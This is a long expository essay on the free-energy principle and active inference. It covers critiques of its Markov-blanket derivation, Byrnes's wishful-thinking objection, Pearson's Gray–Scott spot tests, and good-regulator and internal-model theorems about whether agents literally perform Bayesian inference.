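Suppose a safe action always has a utility of 3, while a gamble has a utility of 5 one time in five and 0 otherwise. The expected utilities are 3 and 1, so the safe action is better. But the sums in the formula are 20.1 for the safe action and 30.5 for the gamble. If the agent starts with equal priors, it infers a 0.60 probability that it gambled. It also infers a 0.97 probability that it won if it gambled, although the real chance of winning is 0.2.

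Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains the error. Assuming that the agent will succeed changes the probabilities of its actions, as intended, but also those of the world's responses, so the agent plans as though it could control chance. Levine keeps the world's probabilities fixed and lets the assumption change only those of the actions. Each action then gets a weight equal to the exponential of its expected utility, and the safe action has a probability of 0.88.

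Inference can't be too optimistic about luck when each action has only one possible result. *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) shows that under those conditions several standard kinds of inference give good plans. When results are uncertain, one of them still finds the best fixed sequence of actions, but it does worse than a planner that can react to what happens along the way. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) infers a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation, rather than a single course of events. Each policy gets a weight that increases with its average return, so a single lucky outcome can't make a bad policy look good.

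The agent's optimism also depends on the scale of the utilities. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the utilities by a number λ before taking exponentials, and links different values of λ to different attitudes to risk. With λ = 1, the agent values the gamble as highly as a guaranteed utility of 3.4. With λ = 0.1, that value falls to 1.2, close to the true average of 1. Reducing λ makes the agent less optimistic, but Levine's method removes the cause of the optimism by stopping the goal from affecting the forecast.

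### Wishful thinking and the common currency

The neuroscience and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*, objects that people can want things they don't expect and expect things they don't want. In the discussion below the post, he adds that merging beliefs with desires makes wishful thinking worse. People sometimes think wishfully, but much less than they could. Byrnes, for example, doesn't keep opening his wallet expecting to find a large wad of cash. He thinks a good design keeps beliefs and desires separate and updates them differently. The agent that inferred a 97 per cent chance of winning its gamble shows what can go wrong without this separation.

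Byrnes also argues that the two kinds of adjustment are different learning problems. When a prediction about a falling ball fails, the ball's actual path shows what the prediction should have been. When an action fails, the result doesn't show which other action would have worked, so the learner has to try alternatives. One equation can cover both cases, but he thinks the brain needs at least partly different algorithms for them. He proposes that a model of the world learns from errors in sensory prediction, while a separate system learns to estimate reward.

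This argument is strong against a theory in which one learning rule does everything, but weaker against the reflex account of movement. A reflex arc doesn't have to learn which muscle to contract if evolution has wired it correctly. No such wiring exists for choices such as which job to take.

Clark defends the view that prediction can account for desire as well as belief. As Junker and colleagues summarise his reply, a desire is a counterfactual prediction of what the agent would observe if it acted, and the precision of the prediction determines how strongly it motivates. Clark believes this gives a richer picture of agency and choice, with many kinds of prediction at different timescales. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark go further, claiming "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions" (quoted by Yon and colleagues).

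Clark's proposal avoids wishful thinking only if the agent can distinguish "if I went to the café, I would have coffee" from "I am having coffee". Once it can, the conditional prediction no longer explains why the agent goes, because someone who dislikes coffee could make the same prediction and stay at home. Clark would have to say that the coffee lover's prediction has higher precision. Yet both people may be equally certain that the café serves coffee, so this precision would measure how much each person wants coffee rather than how sure they are of getting it.

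Other defenders accept some wishful thinking. Junker and colleagues cite Wanja Wiese, who writes that adaptive action, according to these theories, includes "systematic misrepresentations of the environment". But an animal that keeps expecting food in a famine also has to judge which of two valleys is more likely to have food, and believing that both have plenty wouldn't help it choose.

*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) goes through his post section by section and finds none of its arguments both valid and strong. The reply still raises a separate objection to active inference as a general theory of agency, and compares the theory to Newtonian mechanics, which is useful despite its limits.

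The philosopher Jakob Hohwy, in *A preposterous principle?*, considers a more limited theory, in which the brain tests hypotheses in order to see but uses other mechanisms to act. Byrnes's view is close to this, because he accepts that the cortex makes explicit predictions and learns from their errors. The free-energy principle is meant to explain much more, and Hohwy compares it with the theory of evolution. But evolution explains both hearts and lungs, though they are different organs, so a principle could apply to all of an animal's behaviour even if its beliefs and desires are separate.

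The idea of a common currency is easier to defend if it means only a common unit. Expected free energy measures both preferences and information in nats, so an agent can weigh a likely meal against the information it would get by looking at a marker. This requires a way to weight preferences against information, but it doesn't require one state to be both a belief and a desire. Junker and colleagues argue that the free-energy principle doesn't require such a state either, if the principle is only a description that an observer can apply to a system.

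## Does everything that persists minimise free energy?

Which systems an observer can describe as minimising free energy depends on what the mathematics requires of them. Friston's 2006 argument relied on an animal's need to avoid surprising signals. In *Life as we know it* (2013), he tried to derive the same conclusion from physics for anything that keeps its form and stays separate from its surroundings. If the derivation works, it applies to a bacterium or a stone as well as a brain.

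### From a steady state to a belief

The derivation starts with a system that moves under a fixed law plus random jostling:

dz/dt = f(z) + noise

Here z lists every variable of the thing and its surroundings, and f, the flow, gives the direction and speed of change at each state. Friston assumes a steady state, in which the probability p(z) of finding the system in each state no longer changes, although the system itself keeps moving. One can then rewrite the flow in terms of p:

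f(z) = Γ ∇ln p(z) + R ∇ln p(z)

The symbol ∇ means the gradient, which points in the direction a quantity rises fastest. The term with Γ, the strength of the jostling, moves the system towards more probable states, which have lower surprisal. The term with R turns the gradient sideways and moves the system along lines of equal probability.

Suppose a room is z degrees away from its usual temperature and returns at half a degree per hour for each degree of deviation, so f = −0.5z. If Γ is 2, the steady state is a Gaussian with a variance of 4. At z = 3 the gradient of ln p is −3/4, and multiplying it by 2 gives −1.5, which is the rate at which the room cools. This term accounts for all of f because nothing can circulate with only one variable. Saying that the room moves towards probable states therefore describes the same motion as saying that it loses heat.

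Next, Friston sorts the variables into four groups. External states, x, lie outside the thing and internal states, i, lie inside it. Between them are sensory states, s, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, a, through which the inside affects the outside. In a bacterium, the membrane could supply the sensory states and the protein filaments beneath it the active ones. The sensory and active states form a Markov blanket if, given their values, the inside and the outside carry no further information about each other:

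p(x, i | s, a) = p(x | s, a) p(i | s, a)

Finally, Friston treats the internal state as the parameter of a belief about the outside. A stone in the open air is an example, with its surface as the blanket. We can suppose for now that the surface screens the core from the air perfectly. We can also suppose that whenever the surface is 6 °C above its long-run average, the core averages 4 °C above its own and the air averages 9 °C above its own, with a standard deviation of 2 °C. An observer can pair these figures, so that a core 4 °C above average stands for the belief "the air is about 9 °C above average, give or take 2 °C". Proportionally, a core 5 °C above average stands for a belief centred on 11.25 °C above average. In his "free energy lemma", Friston claims that internal and active states change in directions that lower the free energy of beliefs like these.

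### Gaps in the derivation

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, divided the argument into six steps and showed that several of the steps leading to its conclusion don't follow. The conclusion, in Friston's words, is that the internal states "will appear to have solved the problem of Bayesian inference".

They began with the claim, in a 2019 monograph by Friston, that if the inside and outside influence each other only through the sensory and active states, those states must form a Markov blanket. This can fail for the stone. Its surface may be equally warm at dawn and at dusk, but at dusk the core still holds the afternoon's heat, while the air is already cooler than the surface. Someone who knows only the surface temperature can then learn something about the air by measuring the core, because the surface's past states affected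 both the core and the air, and its present state doesn't record them.

Biehl and colleagues built a linear system with one variable in each of the four groups and no direct influence between inside and outside. Their figures imply that the inside and outside still have a correlation of 0.15 when the blanket's state is fixed. Friston's derivation also dropped the circulating flow that links one group to another, for example internal to sensory states. Biehl and colleagues showed that this flow can exist even in a system with a perfect blanket.

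Biehl and colleagues then disproved the lemma itself. It requires the KL divergence between the belief and the correct posterior to stay constant as the internal state changes. Suppose the stone's surface stays at 6 °C while its core drifts by chance from 4 °C to 5 °C. The correct distribution for the air stays centred on 9 °C, because the surface is a perfect blanket in this example, but the belief that the observer reads off the core moves to 11.25 °C. The divergence grows from 0 to 0.63 nats. A different way of assigning beliefs to core temperatures might avoid this, but they gave examples of systems for which no assignment works.

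Even where an assignment exists, it needn't be accurate. An observer could assign the stone the belief that the air is 100 °C above average, whatever the temperature of its core. The gap would then be enormous, but it would have no slope because it would be the same at every core temperature. Friston had argued that a gap with no slope must be zero. Biehl and colleagues proved that such a gap can be arbitrarily large.

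Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021) replied in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* that some of these points were correct but none undermined the principle. They conceded two omissions. Early papers hadn't stated explicitly that the principle applies only where a Markov blanket emerges from sparse coupling, meaning that no variable is influenced by all the others. This condition also rules out some of the circulating flow between groups. The 2013 paper also hadn't specified that beliefs belong to the average internal state for a given blanket state. For a surface at 6 °C, that average is always 4 °C, whatever the core's current temperature, so the chance drift no longer matters.

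Friston and colleagues answered that only the slope of the gap affects the flow, not its size. They admitted that nothing guarantees that the gap is constant, and settled for the claim that one can always read a system's movement towards its steady state as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference".

Some papers had used averages before the reply, and Biehl and colleagues had already commented on the change. They considered it a different proposal, to which their counterexamples don't apply, but they saw a drawback. The blanket alone determines the average internal state, so this average can't carry any information about the outside that the blanket lacks. In the example, saying that the core averages 4 °C just restates that the surface is at 6 °C. Using averages saves the mathematics by making the actual temperature of the stone's core irrelevant to what the stone "believes".

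### How many systems qualify?

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined how often the repaired conditions hold. They chose the simplest systems that could meet them, in which each variable drifts back to its average while weakly influencing some of the others. They compared three patterns of influence between groups of variables: the general loop in Friston's papers, a one-way circle, and a loop in which linked groups influence each other equally. They also varied how many terms of the approximation they kept, since later terms matter more as the variables influence each other more strongly.

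With only the first term, every system with the right wiring has a Markov blanket. When the second term is included, the blanket generally disappears if a sensory or active variable directly influences both the inside and the outside, unless several such effects cancel out. The one-way circle keeps its blanket with both terms included, but usually loses it when the couplings are stronger.

A smaller example of the same type shows how little the weak-coupling result guarantees. One blanket variable pushes on one inside variable and one outside variable with strength c, and nothing else interacts. If c is 1, the inside and outside variables have a correlation of 0.33, which falls to 0.20 once the blanket variable is fixed. If c is 0.1, the correlation falls from 0.005 to 0.0025. This remaining correlation is tiny only because the original correlation was already small, and fixing the blanket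 variable removed just half of it.

The restriction on circulating flow was even tighter. To remove this flow between groups, Aguilera and colleagues had to make the influences symmetric, so that each group affects its neighbour as strongly as the neighbour affects it. Living things seldom interact with their surroundings this way. Light from a tree changes the state of an eye, but the eye has no comparable effect on the tree.

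Aguilera and colleagues asked whether the free-energy gradient predicts the behaviour of systems that do meet all these conditions. The derivation connects the gradient to the average flow, which is the average rate of change over all the occasions when the blanket is in a given state. But a system's state on a particular occasion also depends on its history. In their simulations, a variable driven by the average flow wandered off at random, while the system's actual variable stayed near its resting value. Reducing the noise a hundredfold made little difference. In another example with two variables, the system spiralled towards its resting state, but the average flow pointed away from it.

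Friston and colleagues compared the averaging to what neuroscientists do when they average many recordings of a brain's response to the same stimulus. Aguilera and colleagues reply with an analogy from evolution. Even if the members of a species maximise fitness on average, that is little help in predicting what one animal will do next, because its behaviour depends on its own history.

Couplings that make up only a narrow range of the mathematical possibilities could still be common in nature, because physical couplings aren't random. Friston and colleagues suggest that the structure they require may be ubiquitous in systems with short-range interactions, such as cells, where the layers of the boundary shield one another. Aguilera and colleagues expect stronger or nonlinear interactions to make the conditions harder to meet, but they didn't test this.

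### A modelling tool or a wall?

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket in the 1980s for a different purpose. In his networks, arrows run from causes to effects, and a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Suppose a network shows that exposure to a virus causes flu, and that both flu and malaria cause fever. The blanket of "flu" is then exposure, fever and malaria. A doctor who knows these three can ignore the patient's job when judging whether the patient has flu, because the job affects the chance of flu only through exposure. Malaria belongs to the blanket because, in a patient with a fever, ruling out malaria makes flu more likely.

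Fever is part of the flu's Markov blanket in the doctor's model, not a physical boundary around the flu, and the blanket would change if the doctor added coughing to the network. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argue in a 2022 paper that writers on free energy confuse this statistical tool with a boundary in the world that limits how influence flows. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026) discusses their paper.

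A boundary and a statistical blanket can each exist without the other. The system with the leftover correlation of 0.15 has a boundary but no blanket. In another of Biehl and colleagues' examples, the inside and outside are independent given the blanket, even though they influence each other directly with a strength of about 0.08. A scientist who finds a Markov blanket in data therefore still has to show that it corresponds to a physical boundary, such as a membrane.

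Pairing internal with external averages doesn't require a blanket either. Aguilera and colleagues found that in many linear systems one can draw up a table like the stone's for almost any set of intermediate variables, as long as the inside and the outside each have at least as many variables as that set.

### A test on self-replicating spots

John Pearson tested for a Markov blanket in a chemical model he first explored in 1993. The Gray–Scott model describes two chemicals that diffuse across a surface. One arrives at a steady rate, and the other, the activator, consumes it to make more of itself. With suitable settings, the activator gathers into spots that grow, stretch and divide, while spots outcompeted by their neighbours die. The spots keep their form, exchange material with their surroundings and interact only locally, so if Friston is right about short-range coupling, they should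 have blankets.

Pearson measured the average concentration of the activator in the core of each spot and in a ring just outside it. He used the net flow of both chemicals across the spot's edge as the blanket. His main run gave 96,315 observations from 500 snapshots. The correlation between the inside and outside concentrations was −0.24, and it weakened only to −0.19 when he controlled for the flow. Another 2,500 simulations gave similar values.

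Correlation misses relationships that aren't straight lines, so he also estimated mutual information, which is zero only if two quantities are independent.

| Blanket variable held fixed | Dependence between inside and outside (nats) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.075 |
| Flow across the edge | 0.130 |
| Concentration at the edge | 0.061 |

Fixing the flow increased the dependence by 73 per cent. Pearson attributes the increase to the flow being a joint effect of the two sides, as fever is of flu and malaria, because it depends on the difference between them. If the flow is known, the concentration on one side therefore provides information about the concentration on the other. Fixing the concentration at the edge, which isn't a joint effect of this kind, reduced the dependence, but only by about a fifth.

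He then tried a thicker blanket, fixing both the flow and the average concentrations in a band around the spot, and measured how much information the inside still carried about the area beyond the band. As a control, he repeated the procedure on disks of the same size where there was no spot.

| Width of band (pixels) | Empty disks (nats) | Spots (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (flow only) | 0.217 | 0.173 |
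| 8 | 0.018 | 0.092 |
| 16 | −0.008 | 0.032 |
| 24 | −0.006 | 0.000 |

(A spot has a radius of about 21 pixels, and the negative values are estimation noise. The 0.173 for spots differs from the earlier 0.130 because Pearson measured the outside slightly differently here.)

A band about as thick as the spot's radius therefore screens the inside almost completely. This supports one reply to Aguilera and colleagues, that we should expect locally coupled systems to have blankets with some thickness. But the empty disks also have such blankets, and theirs are thinner. In this model, a thick blanket is a by-product of diffusion and doesn't distinguish an organism-like spot from any other patch of the surface.

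The study is a single-author preprint covering one model at one setting, and another choice of blanket variable might do better. Pearson also reduced each side to a single number, which can hide dependence but shouldn't create it, so this doesn't undermine his main result. The equations have no random noise, whereas Friston's derivation assumes some. Pearson also looked at one instant at a time, so he couldn't take the boundary's past into account, much like an observer of the stone who doesn't know whether it is dawn or dusk.

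### From states to histories

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, reformulated the principle to take the past into account. They assign probabilities to whole paths, the courses a system can take over time, and no longer assume a steady state. This suits organisms better, since they grow, age and die, and any long-run steady state they reach comes after death.

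Given the complete path of the blanket over time, the path of the inside should now carry no information about the path of the outside. For the stone, a full record of its surface temperature would show whether it was dawn or dusk, so measuring its core would add nothing.

This reformulation removes the difficulty that Biehl and colleagues raised about wiring. The probability of a joint history is a product of terms, one for each small change in each variable. If the inside and outside influence each other only through the blanket, and the random noise in each variable is independent of the rest, then no term contains both an internal and an external variable. The product therefore splits into a part for the inside and a part for the outside. This wiring guarantees a blanket over histories, as long as the inside and outside were independent to start with, given the blanket's initial state.

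The new version also limits its claim about inference to "certain kinds of particles", where a particle is any thing together with its blanket. "Conservative" particles are large enough for random jostling to average out, so they always follow their most probable path. For them, the difference between average and actual behaviour that troubled Aguilera and colleagues disappears, but only by assumption. Particles with active states can look as though they seek information and preferred outcomes. In "strange" particles, the active states affect the inside only through the senses, so the particle appears to infer its own actions as well as the outside world. Friston and colleagues suggest that only strange particles may be suitable for describing sentient behaviour.

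The older version is still in use. According to Pearson, a 2023 paper by Friston and others requires a steady state, a blanket at each moment, and a smooth map between the average internal and external states. Pearson's results are evidence against that version for the thin boundaries he tried. To test the version with paths, he would have to condition on the history of a spot's edge.

### Stones, candles and the charge of triviality

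In the new version, the most probable path is the one a system takes when nothing disturbs it. A conservative particle that "takes the path of least surprisal" therefore only follows its own law of motion, as the cooling room did. Critics conclude that the principle is true of so many systems that it reveals very little about any particular one. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, point out that pendulums, power grids and candles may all have probabilistic steady-state descriptions, just as organisms do. In their view, organisms differ because they keep rebuilding the structures that keep them going, and the mathematics doesn't identify which systems do that.

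Writers on free energy sometimes claim that an agent learns an internal model of its environment in order to minimise free energy. Byrnes replies that the principle applies to every living thing by definition, whereas a particular organism might not learn such a model. He imagines a simple organism that evolved in perfectly uniform surroundings. It would have no use for learning and wouldn't evolve the machinery for it, but the principle would apply to it as much as to a human. Byrnes compares saying that an organism learns because of the free-energy principle to saying that stars burn hydrogen because of Hamiltonian mechanics, a general formulation of the laws of motion that holds for everything, whether or not it burns hydrogen.

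Pearson's spots are a real example. He treated the inside of each spot as encoding a belief about the outside, calculated its variational free energy, and followed it through 689 divisions. The free energy rose as a spot approached division and fell afterwards. This need not be a sign of inference, because a much simpler measure, the difference between a spot's profile and the average profile, rose and fell almost identically. The two chemical equations that generate the spots contain no beliefs, and Pearson supplied the statistical model himself.

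Many defenders accept that the principle is close to a tautology and deny that this is a fault. Maxwell Ramstead and colleagues, in a 2023 paper on "Bayesian mechanics", compare it to the principle of stationary action in physics. According to that principle, a thrown ball follows a path for which small changes would leave a quantity called the action almost unchanged. No experiment on a ball tests the principle by itself. A physicist must first specify the ball's energy, and can then derive a path to compare with the real one. Similarly, a neuroscientist specifies a generative model, derives how an animal should behave if it minimises free energy under that model, and tests the result. Friston and colleagues write in their reply to Biehl that the principle is, by itself, "just a theoretical exercise", and that it becomes interesting when someone uses it to build a system from a generative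 model.

Byrnes's point about learning holds under this defence, because any evidence would be for or against the generative model. DishBrain, a 2022 experiment by Brett Kagan and colleagues that defenders often cite, is an example. The team grew human or rodent neurons on an array of electrodes and connected them to a simulated game of *Pong*. Drawing on active inference, they gave the cultures structured feedback about how they were playing. They reported that the cultures showed signs of learning within five minutes and that controls didn't. As with predictive coding, the result is evidence about a specific hypothesis, in this case about how neurons respond to feedback, and not about the principle itself.

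The comparison with physics also sets a standard of usefulness. Byrnes accepts Hamiltonian mechanics because people working on practical physics problems keep running into it, for instance when they need to find which quantities are conserved. He has yet to see a concrete claim about how the brain works that is easier to express with free energy than without it. Defenders could answer him with an example. But to show that a bacterium learns, a biologist would still have to expose some bacteria to a new condition, return them to the old one, and check whether they now behave differently from the rest.

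## Does the agent itself perform Bayesian inference?

An observer can correctly describe a system as minimising free energy even if the system doesn't represent probabilities or apply Bayes' rule. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, compare assuming that the system must do these things to misreading Coulomb's law, which gives the force between two electrons from the distance between them. An electron obeys the law without measuring that distance or calculating anything.

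Saying that a system "performs inference" can mean any of three things. The matching claim is that the system's states change as the equations for minimising free energy require. The encoding claim is that, in addition, its internal states represent beliefs, and when an input changes the state, the new state represents the belief that Bayes' rule would give. The computing claim is that the mechanism also holds something like a prior and a likelihood and calculates the new belief from them. Literal inference requires computing, while as-if inference requires only matching or an encoding that an observer supplies.

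### A thermostat and a steam engine

The integral thermostat described earlier changes the heater's power, P, at a rate proportional to its error:

dP/dt = k (m − y)

Here y is the reading, m is the set point and k is the gain. Friston's "Bayesian thermostat" acts to reduce the two squared errors given earlier, ½ a (y − μ)² and ½ b (μ − m)², where μ is the thermostat's estimate of the temperature. If the prior is so precise that μ never moves from m, only the first term is left, and its slope with respect to the reading is a(y − m). Suppose for simplicity that one unit of power raises the reading by one degree. An agent that adjusts the power P to go down this slope follows dP/dt = a(m − y), which is the equation for the ordinary thermostat with a in place of k. The matching claim is therefore true of every integral thermostat.

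In the Bayesian version, though, a is the precision of the sensor (1/s²). If k is 4, the thermostat "believes" that its sensor is typically wrong by half a degree. The engineer may have chosen 4 only because a higher gain made the heating oscillate. If someone fits a much noisier sensor, an agent that learned of the change would lower its gain, but the thermostat's gain would stay the same. The thermostat's behaviour doesn't determine the precision either, because a precision of 2 with adjustments twice as large also gives a gain of 4. And since μ stays at m, the thermostat would have to "believe" that the room is at 20 °C while heating it from 15 °C.

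A more famous case is the Watt governor, James Watt's device for evening out the speed of a steam engine's heavy flywheel. As *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) describes, the flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two metal balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage from the arms closes the steam valve. A computer doing the same job would measure the speed, compare it with a target, calculate a correction and adjust the valve. The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in the 1990s that the governor does the job without representing anything, and that minds might be more like the governor than the computer.

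Baltieri and colleagues wrote down a generative model for this device. The arm angle y is the governor's observation, x is a hidden state of the engine, and m is the angle at which the arms settle under the present load:

y = x + noise

dx/dt = −α (x − m) + noise

They assumed that α is very large, so that the governor's estimate of x goes straight to m. To reduce free energy, the governor must then act against the gap between y and m. With one more choice, explained below, this gives

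rate of change of engine speed = −(c/I) sin(m) (y − m)

where c is a constant that relates the arms' height to the engine's torque, and I is the flywheel's moment of inertia, its resistance to changes in rotation. Engineers had derived the same equation from ordinary mechanics in the nineteenth century for an engine near its steady speed.

To make the two equations agree, Baltieri and colleagues had to set the precision of the governor's "senses" to c/I. An observer must therefore halve that precision if the flywheel's inertia doubles, even though the arms still register the speed just as well as before. They also point out that one could swap the roles and treat the engine as an agent that controls its observations of the governor. They conclude that looking for the generative model inside the governor is a category mistake, because the noise terms and the large α belong to the scientist's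 description. They still think the description is useful because it connects results from control theory, psychology and physics.

*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) distinguishes being a model from having one. To an outside observer, the governor is a model of the engine because its arm angle tracks the engine's speed. A brain may also have a model, which it could use to imagine things that aren't happening.

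### What Conant and Ashby proved

One argument for taking inference literally is that nothing can regulate well without a model. It usually rests on a theorem from Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In their set-up, the system is in one of several states, the regulator makes a response, and a fixed table gives the outcome for each combination. The best regulator minimizes the entropy of the outcomes.

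Suppose a regulator's responses in cold weather sometimes lead to 19 °C and sometimes to 20 °C. It could lower the entropy of the temperature by always producing whichever of the two is already more common overall. An optimal regulator's responses to any one state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it remains optimal if it always uses just one of them. So there is always an optimal regulator whose response is a function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

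Conant and Ashby's result is weaker than their title suggests. If a house has two identical heaters, a regulator that tosses a coin to choose between them is also optimal, although its response isn't a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby exclude such regulators as unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, therefore say that the proof covers only some good regulators, a gap that two earlier blog posts had also noticed. The function can also be constant, in which case the "model" is a single response to everything. Low entropy isn't the same as success either, since the temperature of a corpse also has low entropy once the body has cooled. Most importantly, nothing in the set-up corresponds to a belief that changes with evidence.

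Conant and Ashby nevertheless concluded that a designer should always begin by building a model. Researchers in artificial life have since built many agents that seem to work without one. For example, a vehicle steers towards a lamp if each of its two light sensors drives the wheel on the opposite side.

### Assigning beliefs to a machine

An interpretation map is an assignment of beliefs to a system's physical states under which its state changes match the required belief updates. Suppose a device has two dials that count how often a coin has landed heads (h) and tails (t). An observer can take each pair of counts to mean that the next toss will be heads with probability

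(h + 1) / (h + t + 2)

After three heads and one tail, this probability is 0.67, and another head raises it to 0.71. Bayes' rule gives the same figures for someone who started out thinking that every bias of the coin was equally likely. But a second observer could map the dials to (h + 10) / (h + t + 20), which suits someone who started out fairly sure that the coin was fair. The same turn of the dial then raises the probability from 0.54 to 0.56. Both maps agree with Bayes' rule at every step, so the encoding claim is true of the dials under two incompatible sets of beliefs. According to Virgo and colleagues, which map is correct is a question about something outside the system, such as its designer's intentions.

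Their own theorem uses a simpler kind of belief, a set of possibilities with no probabilities attached. It applies to an agent and an environment that interact in steps. At each step the agent acts, the environment changes and produces a sensor reading, and the agent's state changes in response. An observer picks a good set, which contains all the combinations of agent and environment states that count as success. A regulating set is a non-empty part of the good set that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. If such a set exists, the agent is a good regulator.

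An on-off thermostat makes a small example. The temperature rises by one degree per step while the heater is on and falls by one degree while it is off. The sensor gives "low" at 19 °C or below, "middle" at 20 °C and "high" at 21 °C or above. A "high" reading turns the switch off, a "low" one turns it on, and a "middle" one leaves it alone. Let the good set contain every combination with a temperature from 19 to 21 °C. A room that starts at 19 °C with the heater on goes through four combinations and then repeats them:

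on at 19, on at 20, off at 21, off at 20

These four form a regulating set. The observer finds what the switch "believes" in each position by listing the temperatures that go with it in the regulating set. "On" then means "19 or 20", and "off" means "20 or 21". The table compares these beliefs with the reasoning of a person who knows how the room works, starts with the same belief and sees the same reading.

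| Switch and its belief | Possible one step later | Reading | The person concludes | New switch position and its belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On: 19 or 20 | 20 or 21 | Middle | 20 | On: 19 or 20 |
| On: 19 or 20 | 20 or 21 | High | 21 | Off: 20 or 21 |
| Off: 20 or 21 | 19 or 20 | Middle | 20 | Off: 20 or 21 |
| Off: 20 or 21 | 19 or 20 | Low | 19 | On: 19 or 20 |

In every row, the switch's new belief includes the person's conclusion. Virgo and colleagues require only this for consistency, because they allow an agent to forget. A belief may be vaguer than the evidence justifies, but it may not rule out a state that the evidence leaves open.

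According to the theorem, for a given good set and regulating set, an agent is a good regulator if and only if the beliefs the observer assigns in this way update consistently, allow at least one possibility in some agent state, and never include a combination outside the good set. The proof is short because the two conditions are nearly the same. If no step takes the pair out of the regulating set, then no step takes the true temperature out of the set of temperatures the switch "believes" possible.

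The theorem is more general than Conant and Ashby's. It has no exception for unnecessarily complex regulators. The good set can also concern the agent's own states, such as its body temperature, but the beliefs are still about the environment. Virgo and colleagues therefore suggest that anything that regulates itself well has a model of its surroundings. Their work grew partly out of trying to remove the approximations from a 2019 version of the free-energy principle. Few of the linear systems that Aguilera and colleagues tested meet the statistical conditions that version needs. The theorem needs no such conditions, but it covers only deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, and extending it to random ones isn't straightforward.

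The beliefs also depend on the observer's choices. If the observer widens the good set to 18–22 °C and takes the largest regulating set inside it, "on" comes to mean "anything from 18 to 21" and "off" to mean "anything from 19 to 22", even though the switch and the room haven't changed. Virgo and colleagues accept this and say that the good set and the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent. They compare this view to Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. The observer's choice isn't arbitrary, because a map is valid only if the system actually changes in the right pattern.

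A model of this kind can also be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the theorem assigns it a single, unchanging belief that the world is somewhere in the regulating set. At the other extreme, the beliefs assigned to a detective change with each clue as the detective rules out suspects. The on-off switch falls in between, with two beliefs and one bit of memory.

Because the theorem holds in both directions, assigning these beliefs to the thermostat adds no information beyond the fact that it regulates the room. The theorem supports a weak form of the encoding claim, one without probabilities, but is not evidence for or against the computing claim.

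### A controller that ignores the evidence

Control engineers have their own result about models, the internal model principle, which goes back to work by Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham in the 1970s. Under certain assumptions, a controller that completely cancels a class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. The integral thermostat is a simple case. Once the room has settled at 20 °C, the thermostat's stored total stays constant, like the outdoor temperature it compensates for. A controller would need an oscillator with a 24-hour period to cancel a disturbance that rises and falls every 24 hours.

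"Model" here means a correspondence between two processes. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) link such models to Bayes' rule. Imagine a heating timer that alternates between a day setting and a night setting. Outside there are four conditions, day and night on odd dates and on even dates. Each condition corresponds to one setting, and the settings change in step with the conditions, so the timer is a model in the engineers' sense. Baltieri and colleagues get beliefs by reading this correspondence in reverse, so that the day setting stands for "it is day, on an odd or an even date". They prove that beliefs obtained in this way always update consistently. Every such model can therefore be interpreted as Bayesian filtering, the tracking of a hidden state that changes over time, although here too the beliefs are sets of possibilities.

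The timer's filtering is unusual because its next setting depends only on its present one, not on observations. Similarly, a person who is certain that night follows day doesn't need to look out of the window. The timer's beliefs also never overlap, whereas both of the on-off switch's beliefs include 20 °C.

The assumptions are also demanding. Once the system has reached its target, the controller must be able to run without feedback. The on-off switch can't, since it needs the thermometer reading to turn off at the right time, even though the temperature never leaves the target range. Baltieri and colleagues make the same point about controllers that keep a noisy system within a margin of error. Under the no-feedback assumption alone, the controller models the whole set-up, including itself. For it to model only the environment, the state of the environment must also fix the state of everything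 else, which they find hard to justify in practice. So their result connects the engineers' models with Bayesian ones, but only in a case where the agent learns nothing from its evidence.

### Realists, instrumentalists and enactivists

Realists about neural inference, such as Hohwy, believe that the brain contains a generative model and computes with it. They can accept that a thermostat's beliefs are only an observer's interpretation, because their case rests on findings about perception and the cortex rather than on a universal principle. But in their paper on the governor, Baltieri and colleagues object that most of this evidence is merely consistent with generative models in the brain. Other mechanisms often predict the same data, as with the connections in the motor cortex.

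Instrumentalists treat the generative model as a scientist's tool. In a 2021 paper, "The Math is not the Territory", the philosopher Mel Andrews argued that the free-energy principle is a formal modelling framework with no empirical content of its own. Thomas van Es similarly argues that scientists' ability to model an organism this way does not show that the organism uses the model. Instrumentalists can still find free energy useful, just as meteorologists use equations to describe the weather without thinking that the atmosphere solves them.

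Critics from the enactive tradition, which explains minds through the activity by which living bodies maintain themselves, raise a different objection. Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer argued in 2022 that even the relevant variables change over an organism's history, so a description that fixes the system's possible states in advance doesn't fit. Kathryn Nave defends a related view in a 2025 book. López-Díaz and Gershenson, who cite her, add that if we call something an agent whenever an observer can name a state it prefers, we lose the distinction between an organism's own norms and those that a user imposes. A thermostat's set point, for example, matters to the people in the house and not to the thermostat. This objection would stand even if the thermostat calculated its beliefs with Bayes' rule, because it concerns where the good set comes from. Virgo and colleagues suggest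 one way to meet it, by letting the good set contain just those states in which the system still exists, which would make it a viability set.

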